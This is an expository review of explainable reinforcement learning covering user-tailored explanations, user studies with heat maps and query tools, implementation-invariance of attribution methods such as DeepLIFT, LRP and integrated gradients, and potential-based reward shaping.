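Somebody has to choose which question an explanation answers. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) complain in *ASQ-IT* that in most existing methods the researchers make this choice, based on what they think is relevant. If that is right, an explanation that is identical for everyone favours users whose question happens to be the one the researchers had in mind.

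People also differ in what they know and why they need an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that trying to serve every purpose at once is counterproductive. For instance, an explanation that helps a researcher find a fault will not help an ordinary user judge when to trust the agent.

Interviews with ten practitioners in *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) also suggest that explanations should depend on who asks. The practitioners used explanation tools for agents in areas such as games, recommender systems and self-driving cars. Three found their tools superficial. One of them used a simple decision tree as a stand-in for the network, and it produced explanations like "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B". Another practitioner had to explain saliency maps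 every time they showed them to end users, and even users familiar with such maps could not see how the highlighted parts led to the decision. A single format would probably not satisfy both practitioners. The complaint about the decision tree could also apply to action reconstruction, which is another simple stand-in.

The same interviews contain the best argument against tailoring explanations too closely to the listener. One practitioner's tool explained that a car had sped up because the next traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The practitioner did not believe the agent could reason this way and suspected that the road simply went downhill. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to the tool's training data, which consisted of explanations written by people who had watched an agent act. The tool therefore produced what a human driver might have said.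 Such an explanation is easy to understand and fits what the listener already knows about driving, but it may have nothing to do with the network.

### User studies

The small experiments by Iyer, Anderson and colleagues gave little sign that heat maps help people predict an agent's next move. A larger study found much the same for other tasks. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed 133 people short clips of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One received the normal game score, one was rewarded only for eating the large power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Half the participants saw randomly chosen clips, and the other half saw clips of important moments, which the program selected by finding states where the best action's Q-value was far above the second best. Within each half, some people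 saw plain clips and others saw clips with heat maps made by a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Participants who saw clips of important moments were better at picking out the objects that mattered most to each agent, scoring 2.5 on average against 1.5 for those who saw random clips (p = 0.008). Adding heat maps made no significant difference to this score or to the choice of the better of two agents. Written descriptions of the agents' strategies were somewhat better with heat maps (2.13 points against 1.50), but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.088). Most people who saw the maps never mentioned them when they justified their answers.

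In the same study, a fixed map may have helped some readers more than others. Nineteen participants had taken a course in AI or done research in it. Among those who saw clips of important moments, the group with heat maps chose the better agent in an average of 2.5 of three comparisons, and the group without them in 1.6. Participants as a whole averaged about 2.1 with or without heat maps. These results are consistent with reading a heat map being a skill, but each group had only four or five trained people, and Huber and colleagues had not planned the comparison and did not test it further.

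Wu and colleagues built a system called LangXRL and tested it with seven developers and seven end users of those developers' agents. The system uses a kind of occlusion, hiding one object at a time from the agent and measuring how much the agent's action probabilities change. It then fills in a template with the object that most influenced the decision and the object that the decision most influenced, for instance "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian." Users can choose which agent and moment to examine, and can edit what the agent observed to see how its behaviour changes. They compared LangXRL with the kind of tool that had learned from human-written explanations.

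The developers had to spot bad decisions, and the researchers had planted ten in each task. In the driving task, they found 87.1 per cent of them with LangXRL and 66.2 per cent with the other tool. All 14 participants then drove a car among the agents, and reached their destination in 90.3 per cent of attempts after using LangXRL and 68.4 per cent after using the other tool. In the strategy game StarCraft II, where they controlled one unit in a team of agents, they won 65.2 per cent of games after using LangXRL and 51.5 per cent after using the other tool. The differences are 21.9 and 13.7 percentage points, but the paper's abstract reports gains of 25.1 and 16.9 per cent, which match neither these differences nor the relative improvements.

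Even with the smaller figures the gains are large, but it isn't clear what produced them. LangXRL differed from the other tool in the source of its explanations, in its graphics and in letting users explore. Every participant also used both systems, so practice with one could have helped with the other. The extra features also had drawbacks. Participants rated LangXRL slightly harder to understand than the other tool's plain sentences, and some did not know how to use the editing function well.

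In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) tested explanations that answer "why not?" questions. They trained an extra network alongside the agent for each source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object. Each network learns how strongly its source influences each action in each state. When a user asks why the agent went down instead of up, the program simulates both routes, compares the average influences along them, and describes the difference in a sentence. For example, it might report that the way up passes close to dangerous blue obstacles.

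Their 81 participants watched an agent find its way to a green square among coloured shapes, some of them dangerous. The researchers arranged the first round so that everyone guessed the agent's route wrongly, then gave an explanation and asked for two more predictions. Both predictions were right for 85.7 per cent of the people who read the "why not" explanations, compared with 66.7 per cent of those who saw the average Q-values of the two routes, 63.2 per cent of those who saw a heat map, and 55 per cent of those who were told only the correct answer. With about 20 people per group, only the difference between the "why not" group and the group told only the correct answer was statistically significant. The heat map showed how valuable each square was to the agent, so it wasn't an attribution, and the result provides little evidence about saliency maps in the usual sense.

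It also doesn't show that people benefit from choosing their own question. There were only two routes, so the program could always identify the alternative. The "why not" sentences also named the dangerous objects, which participants needed to know for their next prediction. With the heat map, they had to work out which objects were dangerous.

The second study by Amitai and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing a fixed explanation with one that follows the user's questions. They gave 13 graduate students a simulated car with a hidden fault. It drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash into other cars. The students had to find out what triggered the change. Five could go through the same 40 clips of important moments in the same order. The other eight used ASQ-IT, which searches a library of recordings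 for clips that match a user's description, such as clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4.

Before they investigated this fault, all the students watched two example clips and wrote down their guesses. Four of the five in the fixed-clip group included the right trigger, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. By the end, only one of the five named the exact trigger, compared with four of the eight. Three of the five had given up the correct answer for a vaguer one, and they couldn't call up the clips that would have confirmed it. Thirteen people are too few for statistics, and one of the researchers sat with each student throughout, but the pattern fits the idea that people need to be able to test their own hypotheses.

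Letting users ask their own questions has risks. In this last task, the ASQ-IT users entered between two and twelve queries and watched between 8 and 72 clips, so each in effect received a different explanation of the same car. Three ended with a partly correct trigger and one with an unrelated one. In an earlier study with 40 people from the general public, most could match queries to descriptions and clips, with about 90 per cent correct on four of six questions. But some confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored part of the query, and a person who makes such a mistake gets a correct answer to a question they did not mean to ask.

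### Ratings and tests

Several of these studies also asked people how satisfied they were. Gyevnar and Towers warn against relying on such ratings, which measure users' opinions of an explanation but not whether it works. This matters especially for tailored explanations, because a false explanation could easily get a high rating if it agrees with what someone already believes.

The article recommends tasks with right and wrong answers instead. Users can predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what would have to change in the state for the agent to act differently. When people and agents work together, researchers can measure the team's score or count how often its members get in each other's way. The article is a proposal and contains no user data. It points out that asking users to predict the agent's next action tests nothing if the explanation already includes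 that action. This problem directly affects action reconstruction, for which a better test would be to change the state and ask what the agent would do.

### Keeping the facts fixed

The two sides may be closer than they look. The definition by Chen and colleagues mentions the user who makes a query, but it doesn't require every user to make the same query. Users could therefore choose the question, the amount of detail and the form of the answer, as long as the facts about the agent stay the same. If $q$ is the question and $E$ is the program that answers it, with settings $\theta$ fixed in advance, then $E_\theta(f,s,q)$ may depend on $q$ but not on who asked it. Answers to different questions must also be compatible. The answers about the pellet and the ghost are compatible because both follow from the same table.

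The method of van der Waa and colleagues shows that a program can work this way. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it moves up and then right, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program takes the agent's learned Q-values, $Q_t$, and adds a second set, $Q_I$, that makes the actions in the user's suggestion more attractive:

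$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

It then simulates the agent twice, once with $Q_t$ and once with $Q_f$. It translates both routes into plain outcomes, such as being in the forest or next to the monster, and reports those that occur on only one route. The learned values never change, whatever the user suggests. People asking about the same agent get different comparisons only when their foils differ.

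The answer still depends on a parameter σ, which controls how fast the extra values fade with distance from the current state. The larger σ is, the longer the simulated agent follows the user's suggestion before returning to its usual behaviour. Two users who set σ differently can therefore get different answers to the same question. The simulation may also rely on a learned model of how the game responds, and any error in that model becomes an error in the answer.

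The extra networks of Alabdulkarim and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whether the fixed facts are true. In the grid of coloured shapes, the networks' combined outputs correctly predicted the agent's actions 72 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent with a trained classifier on top. Agreement rose above 90 per cent in states where one of the influences was strong. In the remaining states, every user may get the same answer to the same question and still learn little about the agent.

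ASQ-IT fails the requirement in a small way. It shows up to four clips at a time, picked at random from those that match the query. Two people who enter the same query can therefore see different clips, and one may see the fault while the other does not. Showing the matching clips in a fixed order would easily fix this.

Varying the amount of detail is risky because leaving something out can change what people conclude. Suppose a beginner hears only that Pac-Man went west for the pellet, while an expert also hears about the ghost. Both explanations are true. But if someone asks what Pac-Man would do if the ghost left, the expert can work out that it would go east (45 against 41), while the beginner will probably still expect it to go west. A short explanation should therefore be true and should not lead people to predictions that the full version contradicts. Researchers can't check every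 possible prediction, but they could check the important ones by giving both groups the kind of test that Gyevnar and Towers propose and seeing whether their answers agree.

Presentation can also change the message. Huber and colleagues rescaled the heat maps for each state so that the brightest point always had the value 1. This makes the maps easier to see, but a state where nothing matters much then has a spot as bright as one where everything depends on a single ghost. The sentences that Alabdulkarim and colleagues generate have a comparable problem. In one example, a robot explains that it would "fear falling down the stairs" on one route and that the other "feels safer", but the networks behind this sentence only estimate the influence of a reward. One participant who had read that one route felt safer wanted to know what made purple circles feel safer than blue squares.

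## Which methods give the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function?

User-invariance is about whether different people get the same explanation for one network. Implementation-invariance has two meanings, both about whether one person gets the same explanation for different networks.

Chen and colleagues use the weak sense, in which the same method must work on any network but may give quite different results for each one.

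The strong sense comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. They call two networks *functionally equivalent* if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however much they differ inside, and they require such networks to receive identical attributions:

$$f(s)=g(s)\ \text{for all } s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A(f,s)=A(g,s)\ \text{for all } s$$

$A$ is the attribution method, with its settings fixed.

Their first reason is that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the input features, and this definition doesn't refer to the inside of the network. Their second reason is that a network often has more weights than its function needs, so different sets of weights can give the same function, and the random starting weights may determine which set training reaches.

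Suppose two Pac-Man agents have different weights but the same Q-values in every state, so they always make the same move. If a heat map highlighted a pellet for one agent and a ghost for the other, the difference would have nothing to do with how they play. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) raises the same concern, that attributions may reflect unimportant features of a network's structure rather than its decisions.

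### Two equal networks

Sundararajan and colleagues show with a pair of tiny networks that some popular methods fail the strong requirement. Writing ReLU(x) for max(0, x), the networks are

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Both networks have two hidden units and one output unit. They differ only in where they subtract 1, which $f$ does in the output unit and $g$ does in the hidden unit for $x_1$.

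The two networks always give the same output. If $x_1$ is at least 1, then ReLU($x_1$) − 1 and ReLU($x_1$ − 1) are equal, so the output units receive the same sum. If $x_1$ is below 1, neither sum can be positive, so both networks return 0.

Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients follows the gradient along the straight line (3α, α) from the baseline to the input. The output is 0 until α reaches 1/2 and then rises, with a gradient of 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. The scores are therefore 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for $x_1$ and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 for $x_2$. The calculation doesn't use the hidden units, so it is the same for $f$ and $g$.

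DeepLIFT's *rescale rule* passes scores back through each ReLU by multiplying them by the ratio of the ReLU's change in output to its change in input.

- In $f$, the sum inside the output unit rises by 2, from −1 to 1. Of this, $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes −1. The output itself rises by only 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5.
- In $g$, the quantity $x_1-1$ rises by 3, from −1 to 2, but its ReLU rises by only 2, which makes the ratio 2/3. The sum inside the output unit rises by 1, from 0 to 1, and so does the output, so the ratio there is 1. The scores are 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 and −1.

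DeepLIFT thus meets the weak requirement but fails the strong one. The same procedure works on both networks without adjustment, but it gives them different scores. This can happen even with a single architecture, because training the same three units twice could produce $f$ once and $g$ once.

### Why the scores differ

Moving from (0, 0) to (3, 1) raises the output by 1, instead of the 3 − 1 = 2 it would without any ReLUs, because one ReLU stays at 0 for part of the way. In $f$, this is the output unit's ReLU, whose input combines both features, so DeepLIFT halves both scores. In $g$, it is the hidden ReLU that receives only $x_1$, so DeepLIFT subtracts the missing 1 entirely from the score of $x_1$.

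Slopes do not have this problem, because of the chain rule of calculus. Multiplying the slopes along each route through the network and adding up the results always gives the slope of the whole function, however one divides it into stages. DeepLIFT and LRP use ratios of finite changes instead, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not hold for these in general. It does hold in the equation they print as an illustration, because each stage has a single quantity and the middle change cancels out. It can fail when a unit combines several inputs, because the unit's ratio then depends on how all of them changed together, and the product of such ratios depends on where the stages begin and end.

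Checking the total does not reveal the problem, because 1.5 − 0.5 and 2 − 1 both equal the change in output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP all preserve this kind of total but distribute it differently.

The most obvious ways to change a network's weights without changing its function are to reorder the hidden units, or to double the weights and the constant going into a hidden ReLU and halve the weights coming out. Neither change affects the scores from DeepLIFT or LRP. However, moving a constant from one layer to another, as between $f$ and $g$, is enough to change them.

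### LRP depends on the rule

LRP is a family of rules, so its scores for $f$ and $g$ mean little until one says which rule produced them. A common choice is the ε-rule, here in the form given by You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_iW_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kW_{kj}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_k x_kW_{kj}\big)}\,R_j$$

$R_j$ is the score of unit $j$, $x_i$ is the value of a unit in the layer below, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight between them. The small number ε prevents division by zero, and we can ignore it in this example. ReLUs pass scores back unchanged. Constants such as the −1 do not appear in the formula.

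The output score to divide is 1. In $f$, the hidden units contribute 3 and −1, a total of 2, so the features get 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, they contribute 2 and −1, a total of 1, so the features get 2 and −1. The scores for both networks are the same as DeepLIFT's.

The result changes if the constant also gets a share. In $f$, the features then contribute 3 and −1 and the constant contributes −1. These add up to the output of 1, so the features get 3 and −1. In $g$, the hidden unit for $x_1$ gets 2, which the rule divides between $x_1$ and the unit's constant in the proportion 3 to −1, so the features again get 3 and −1. In a network made of linear layers and ReLUs, this version of the rule always gives each feature its slope times its value, because each unit's value cancels out between one layer and the next. It therefore passes the strong test, but it shares plain gradient's weakness where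 the output has levelled off.

| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Occlusion | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Shapley values | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, ε-rule without constants | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, ε-rule with constants | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
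| LRP, positive contributions only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

A method that gives different explanations for one pair of equivalent networks is not implementation-invariant. A method that gives the same explanation for that pair may still fail on others, as the last two methods in the table do.

The *z⁺ rule* is the version of LRP that counts only positive contributions. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tested it on an image classifier rewired so that parts of the picture could not affect the output. They then added a layer with two extra units. One summed the activity from the disconnected parts, and the other computed the negative of that sum. The next layer added the two together, so they cancelled out and the output stayed the same. But the z⁺ rule leaves out the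 negative unit, and nearly all of the score moved to the disconnected parts. As a made-up example, if the connected part contributes 1 and the two extra units contribute 9 and −9, the disconnected part gets 90 per cent of the credit for an output it cannot affect.

Guided backpropagation can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. For $y=x_1-x_2$ at (3, 1), a network without ReLUs gets the ordinary slopes, 1 and −1. Another network can compute the same function as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. The method discards the signal that travels back to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ because it is negative, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ is at 0 and passes nothing back, so the score of $x_2$ is 0 instead of −1.

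LRP also needs a rule for multiplication if the network has an attention layer. You et al. examine one that splits the score equally between two factors. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ equals 24 at (2, 3, 4). The rule gives the features scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first. Occlusion with zeros gives each feature 24 in both networks. The order can vary in practice because some simplified attention layers multiply three matrices, and either pair can be multiplied first. When You et al. built small image classifiers that differed only in this order, LRP's scores also differed.

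### A verdict on each method

Methods that use only the network's outputs pass the strong test. Occlusion, object saliency, the blur method, SARFA, LIME and Shapley values all run the network on altered states and compare the outputs, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) gives this as the general reason why black-box methods satisfy the axiom.

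The settings must be the same for both networks, though. LIME must use the same altered copies of the input, and sampled Shapley values must use the same random orders. The states that fill in for unknown features must also match, which is easier to overlook. If an analyst takes these states from each network's own training games, two networks that compute the same function but have different training histories can get different Shapley values.

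Fast approximations may also lack implementation invariance even when the exact method has it. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) describes DeepSHAP as approximating Shapley values layer by layer and combining the results with DeepLIFT. DeepSHAP therefore depends on the network's internal structure, as DeepLIFT does.

Plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients give the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function because they depend only on the function's slopes. The exception is at kinks, where a function has no slope. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max($x_1$, $x_2$) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). This function has a kink wherever the two features are equal, as they are along the whole straight path from baseline to input, so integrated gradients has no defined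 value.

Software returns numbers anyway, usually by setting the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, and the scores then depend on how the network computes the function. Computing the maximum as ReLU($x_1-x_2$) + $x_2$ gives scores of 0 and 1, while computing it as ReLU($x_2-x_1$) + $x_1$ gives 1 and 0. Such ties are possible in Pac-Man's grids because every pellet goes from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the state. However, a trained network would rarely treat two pellets exactly alike, and replacing the ReLUs with a smooth approximation gives each feature 1/2 in both versions.

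Grad-CAM's explanation can change when the convolutional layers change, even if the network's output does not. An engineer could add a convolutional layer that copies every grid and adds 2 to each entry, then adjust the next layer to subtract the effect. If Grad-CAM's weights add up to 1, a spot that was dark because its weighted sum was −1 would now have a sum of 1 and light up. Rao and colleagues note that Grad-CAM in its usual form treats all the convolutional layers as a preprocessing step. If those layers are accepted as fixed, Grad-CAM uses only values and slopes, so it gives the same explanation whenever the rest of the network computes the same function.

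Zhuo and Ge use a similar argument for their method, IG², which replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with one that depends on an inner layer, normally the last one before the output. They state that IG² satisfies implementation-invariance, but they extend the definition to count two networks as equal only if they also agree at that inner layer. IG² can fail under the original definition, which only requires the networks to compute the same function.

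Attention maps can differ between two networks that compute the same function. For example, if later layers multiply an attention layer's output by zero, any change to its attention weights changes the map but not the network's output.

| Method | Weak sense: what the recipe needs | Strong sense: same scores for equal networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slopes | Yes, except at kinks |
| SmoothGrad | Slopes | Yes, with the same noise |
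| Integrated gradients | Slopes | Yes, unless the path follows a kink |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | Yes |
| Blur-based saliency | An image and logits | Yes, if the logits are equal |
| Object saliency | An image and Q-values | Yes |
| SARFA | Q-values of all actions | Yes |
| LIME | Outputs only | Yes, with the same altered copies |
| Shapley values | Outputs only | Yes, with the same fill-in states |
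| DeepLIFT | A rule for each type of unit | No |
| LRP | A rule for each type of layer | No, apart from the ε-rule with constants in ReLU networks |
| Guided backpropagation | ReLUs | No |
| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer | Only if the convolutional layers count as fixed |
| Attention map | An attention layer | No |

Chen and colleagues describe the five attribution methods they chose (plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion and SARFA) as implementation-invariant for any deep Q-network. Their claim requires only the weak sense of the property, but all five methods also satisfy the strong sense, apart from the problem with kinks. The restriction to deep Q-networks matters for SARFA because it uses Q-values, which agents that learn a policy directly may not have.

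### The path-method theorem

The strong test is easy to pass. A method that gives every feature a score of 1 passes, and so does one that marks every edge on the screen without using the network. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore combine the axiom with others and state a theorem about which methods satisfy them all.

The theorem concerns *path methods*. These move from the baseline to the actual state along some route γ, and at each point credit a feature with its slope times the distance that it has just moved:

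$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients takes the straight route. In the example with two pellets where either one is enough, with a route that adds all of pellet *a* before pellet *b*, *a* scores 1 and *b* scores 0. Averaging these scores with those from the reverse route gives the Shapley values, 1/2 each.

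Sundararajan and colleagues state that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy four axioms: implementation-invariance in the strong sense, completeness, and two of Shapley's conditions. Shapley's two are *linearity*, which is his condition about weighted sums, and a score of zero for any feature that never makes a difference.

Plain gradient and occlusion fail completeness, for example. Their scores for $f$ and $g$ add up to 0, although the output changes by 1.

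The proof relies on a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 about dividing the cost of a shared project among its participants. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the theorem does not apply to neural networks and that the claim it was used to prove is false as stated.

Part of the problem is the theorem's wording, which leaves out averages of several path methods even though they also satisfy the four axioms. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) had already stated the theorem with averages included.

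The more serious problem is that Friedman assumes that a larger demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, so attributions must allow negative scores, and this also allows routes that double back. Take the function $x_1x_2$ at (1/2, 1) with baseline (0, 0). A route could raise $x_1$ to 1, raise $x_2$ to 1, then lower $x_1$ to 1/2. The output stays at 0 during the first step, rises by 1 during the second and falls by 1/2 during the third. The scores are −1/2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, which add up to 1/2 as required. But $x_1$ has a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. Routes that never double back, and averages of such routes, cannot produce this result.

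Lundstrom and colleagues fix the theorem by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if moving features from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the zero-score requirement are exactly the averages of forward-only path methods. Under some extra conditions, the result also covers networks with ReLUs. They leave open whether the four original axioms allow anything besides averages of path methods if paths may double back.

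Whether Shapley values belong to this family depends on how the analyst fills in unknown features. Janzing and colleagues consider a function that returns $x_1$, applied to data in which $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and both are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the conditional approach gives $x_2$ a score of 1/4, although the function never uses it. The marginal approach gives it 0, as the axiom requires.

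Even the repaired theorem does not single out integrated gradients. Other researchers later found more paths that treat interchangeable features equally, although Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that only the straight path does. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn showed that the straight path is the only forward-only path that also keeps the scores the same when a feature's units change, say from metres to centimetres.

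The repaired theorem does not list implementation-invariance among its axioms, because Lundstrom and colleagues define an attribution method as something that depends only on the input, the baseline and the function. That definition already excludes DeepLIFT and LRP. Janzing and colleagues remark in a footnote that the axiom is "pointless" if it refers to functions rather than algorithms. The theorem therefore gives no reason to accept implementation-invariance and only shows what follows for people who already do.

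### Objections to the axiom

The developers of LRP have a reason to reject implementation invariance, or at least to accept it only with conditions. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), who include three of LRP's original developers, agree in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* that invariance is desirable if a network is viewed as a function. But LRP treats a prediction as the result of messages passing between units, so in that view the network's structure is supposed to affect the explanation.

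They also offer a practical remedy called *canonization*, which means rewriting the network in a standard form before explaining it. Their main target is batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales and shifts its inputs. After training, the scaling and the shift are fixed, so an engineer can usually merge them into a neighbouring layer without changing any output. In tests on several image classifiers and a network that answers questions about pictures, this generally improved the explanations, although the effect varied with the measure of quality. But canonization only removes differences that somebody has written a rule for. The networks $f$ and $g$ contain no batch normalisation, so merging such layers would not change them, and DeepLIFT would still give them different scores.

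A second defence is that a method can fail on specially constructed networks and still work well on ordinary ones. Rao and colleagues found some support for this. They built grids of four pictures and measured how much of the score each method placed on the picture it was supposed to explain. LRP could do better than all the other methods, including some that satisfy the axiom, but it needed carefully chosen rules, and its results were sensitive to the network's architecture and to how the network was implemented. Analysts studying agents usually have no known answer to check the result against, so they would not know whether the rules suited the network.

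The most fundamental objection comes from researchers who want to know how a network computes its output. They think two networks that reach the same output in different ways should get different explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address the logic the network uses.

Lundstrom and colleagues extended integrated gradients to score individual neurons inside a network, and applied the method to an image with two traffic lights. The network was 98 per cent confident in its classification, and most of the attribution lay on the light on the right. They then switched off the 1 per cent of neurons in one layer that had contributed most to the scores in that area. The network's confidence rose to more than 99 per cent, but the attribution moved to the light on the left. The result identifies particular neurons, so it can't carry over to a network that computes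 the same function with different neurons.

This is a good reason not to apply the axiom to explanations of a network's inner workings, but a weaker defence of input scores that vary with the wiring. Someone who sees that DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ a score of 2 in one network and 1.5 in another can't tell whether the networks behave differently or only subtract 1 in different places. The hidden units show directly where each network subtracts the 1. At the input (3, 1), the unit for $x_1$ has the value 3 in $f$ and 2 in $g$, because $g$ has already subtracted the 1.

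## When do two networks count as the same agent?

The strong sense of implementation-invariance requires equal attributions for two networks whose outputs are equal on every input. An agent's network outputs Q-values, but the game only receives a single action, and it only presents some of the inputs that the network could process. Two agents can therefore be equal in at least four respects:

- Their networks return equal Q-values on every input.
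- They give each action the same probability on every input.
- They prefer the same action on every input.
- They prefer the same action in every state that occurs when they play.

Agents that meet one of these conditions also meet the conditions below it, but not necessarily the ones above. If the output to explain is a Q-value, the axiom covers only agents that meet the first condition.

### One choice, different scores

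Suppose an agent can see two pellets, a near one to the west and a far one to the east. Let $n$ be 1 if the near pellet is there and 0 if it is not, and let $m$ do the same for the far pellet. The agent's Q-values, again invented, are

$$Q_{\text{west}} = 2n, \qquad Q_{\text{east}} = m$$

With both pellets present, the Q-value is 2 for west and 1 for east, so the agent goes west. SARFA turns Q-values into probabilities with a formula called the *softmax*, which gives west a probability of 0.73.

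The table shows what happens to the occlusion scores for "west" if a second network adds $5m$ to both Q-values and a third multiplies both by 10. The near pellet's score comes first in each pair.

| Network | West, east | Probability of west | Scores from the Q-value | Scores from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 0.73 | 2, 0 | 0.46, −0.15 |
| Both plus $5m$ | 7, 6 | 0.73 | 2, 5 | 0.46, −0.15 |
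| Both times 10 | 20, 10 | 0.99995 | 20, 0 | 0.9999, −0.00005 |

Adding $5m$ to both values doesn't change the gap between them, so the choice and the probabilities stay the same whichever pellets are present. But removing the far pellet now lowers the value of west from 7 to 2, so the far pellet's score rises from 0 to 5, above the near pellet's score of 2. A heat map for "west" would therefore be brightest at the far pellet, which is in the east. Plain gradient and integrated gradients also give the far pellet a score of 5, because the function is linear.

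Explaining the probability instead of the Q-value solves this problem, as it did for the distant capsule in the earlier Pac-Man example. *Towards Behavior-Level Explanation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of Chen, Wang and colleagues' paper (2020), defines both as possible outputs to explain.

Multiplying by 10 changes the scores computed from the probabilities. The agent still goes west, but the far pellet's score shrinks from −0.15 to almost zero, because west is already so probable that removing the pellet can barely make it more likely. With integrated gradients and an empty baseline, the score instead grows in magnitude, from −0.23 to −0.50. Yet the networks may differ only because one designer counted a pellet as 1 point and another as 10.

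Whether the two networks count as the same agent depends on how they use their Q-values. A deep Q-network that always takes the action with the largest value plays identically before and after the multiplication. An agent that samples its moves from the softmax probabilities would go east 27 per cent of the time before the multiplication and almost never after it, so its explanation ought to change.

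For agents that always take the best action, one remedy is to explain the gap $Q_{\text{west}} - Q_{\text{east}}$ and express each score as a share of the total. The near pellet's share is then 2/3 and the far pellet's is −1/3 for all three networks. But the shares can still differ between networks that make the same choices. If a fourth network cubed the original Q-values, its shares would be 8/9 and −1/9.

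Agents that prefer the same actions are only guaranteed to share the choice itself, coded as 1 for west and 0 for anything else. Occlusion applied to this output would give the near pellet a score of 1 and the far pellet 0, which leaves out that the far pellet counts in favour of east. Gradients don't help either, because the output is flat except where the choice changes.

### Reward shaping

*Reward shaping*, a common training technique, produces the kind of shift shown in the second row of the table. A designer adds extra rewards to guide the agent while it learns, but the agent may learn to collect these rewards and neglect the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20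 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to extra rewards that do not come from a *potential*. A potential is a number Φ(s) for each state, and the safe form of extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

As Klassen shows, subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the best Q-values turns it into the same equation for the game with the extra rewards. The new Q-values are therefore

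$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The potential depends only on the state, so the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount and the best action doesn't change.

Adding $5m$ to both Q-values corresponds to the potential Φ = −5m. With γ = 0.95, the agent receives an extra 5 − 4.75 = 0.25 for every step on which the far pellet is still there afterwards, and an extra 5 when it eats the pellet. This looks like a strong incentive to go and eat it. But if the agent first takes $T$ other steps, the extra rewards come to

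$$0.25\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}) + 5\gamma^{T} = 5(1-\gamma^{T}) + 5\gamma^{T} = 5$$

The extra rewards total 5 no matter when the agent eats the pellet. They also total 5 if it never does, provided that the potential is 0 once the game has ended. They therefore favour no action over any other, although every Q-value now includes them.

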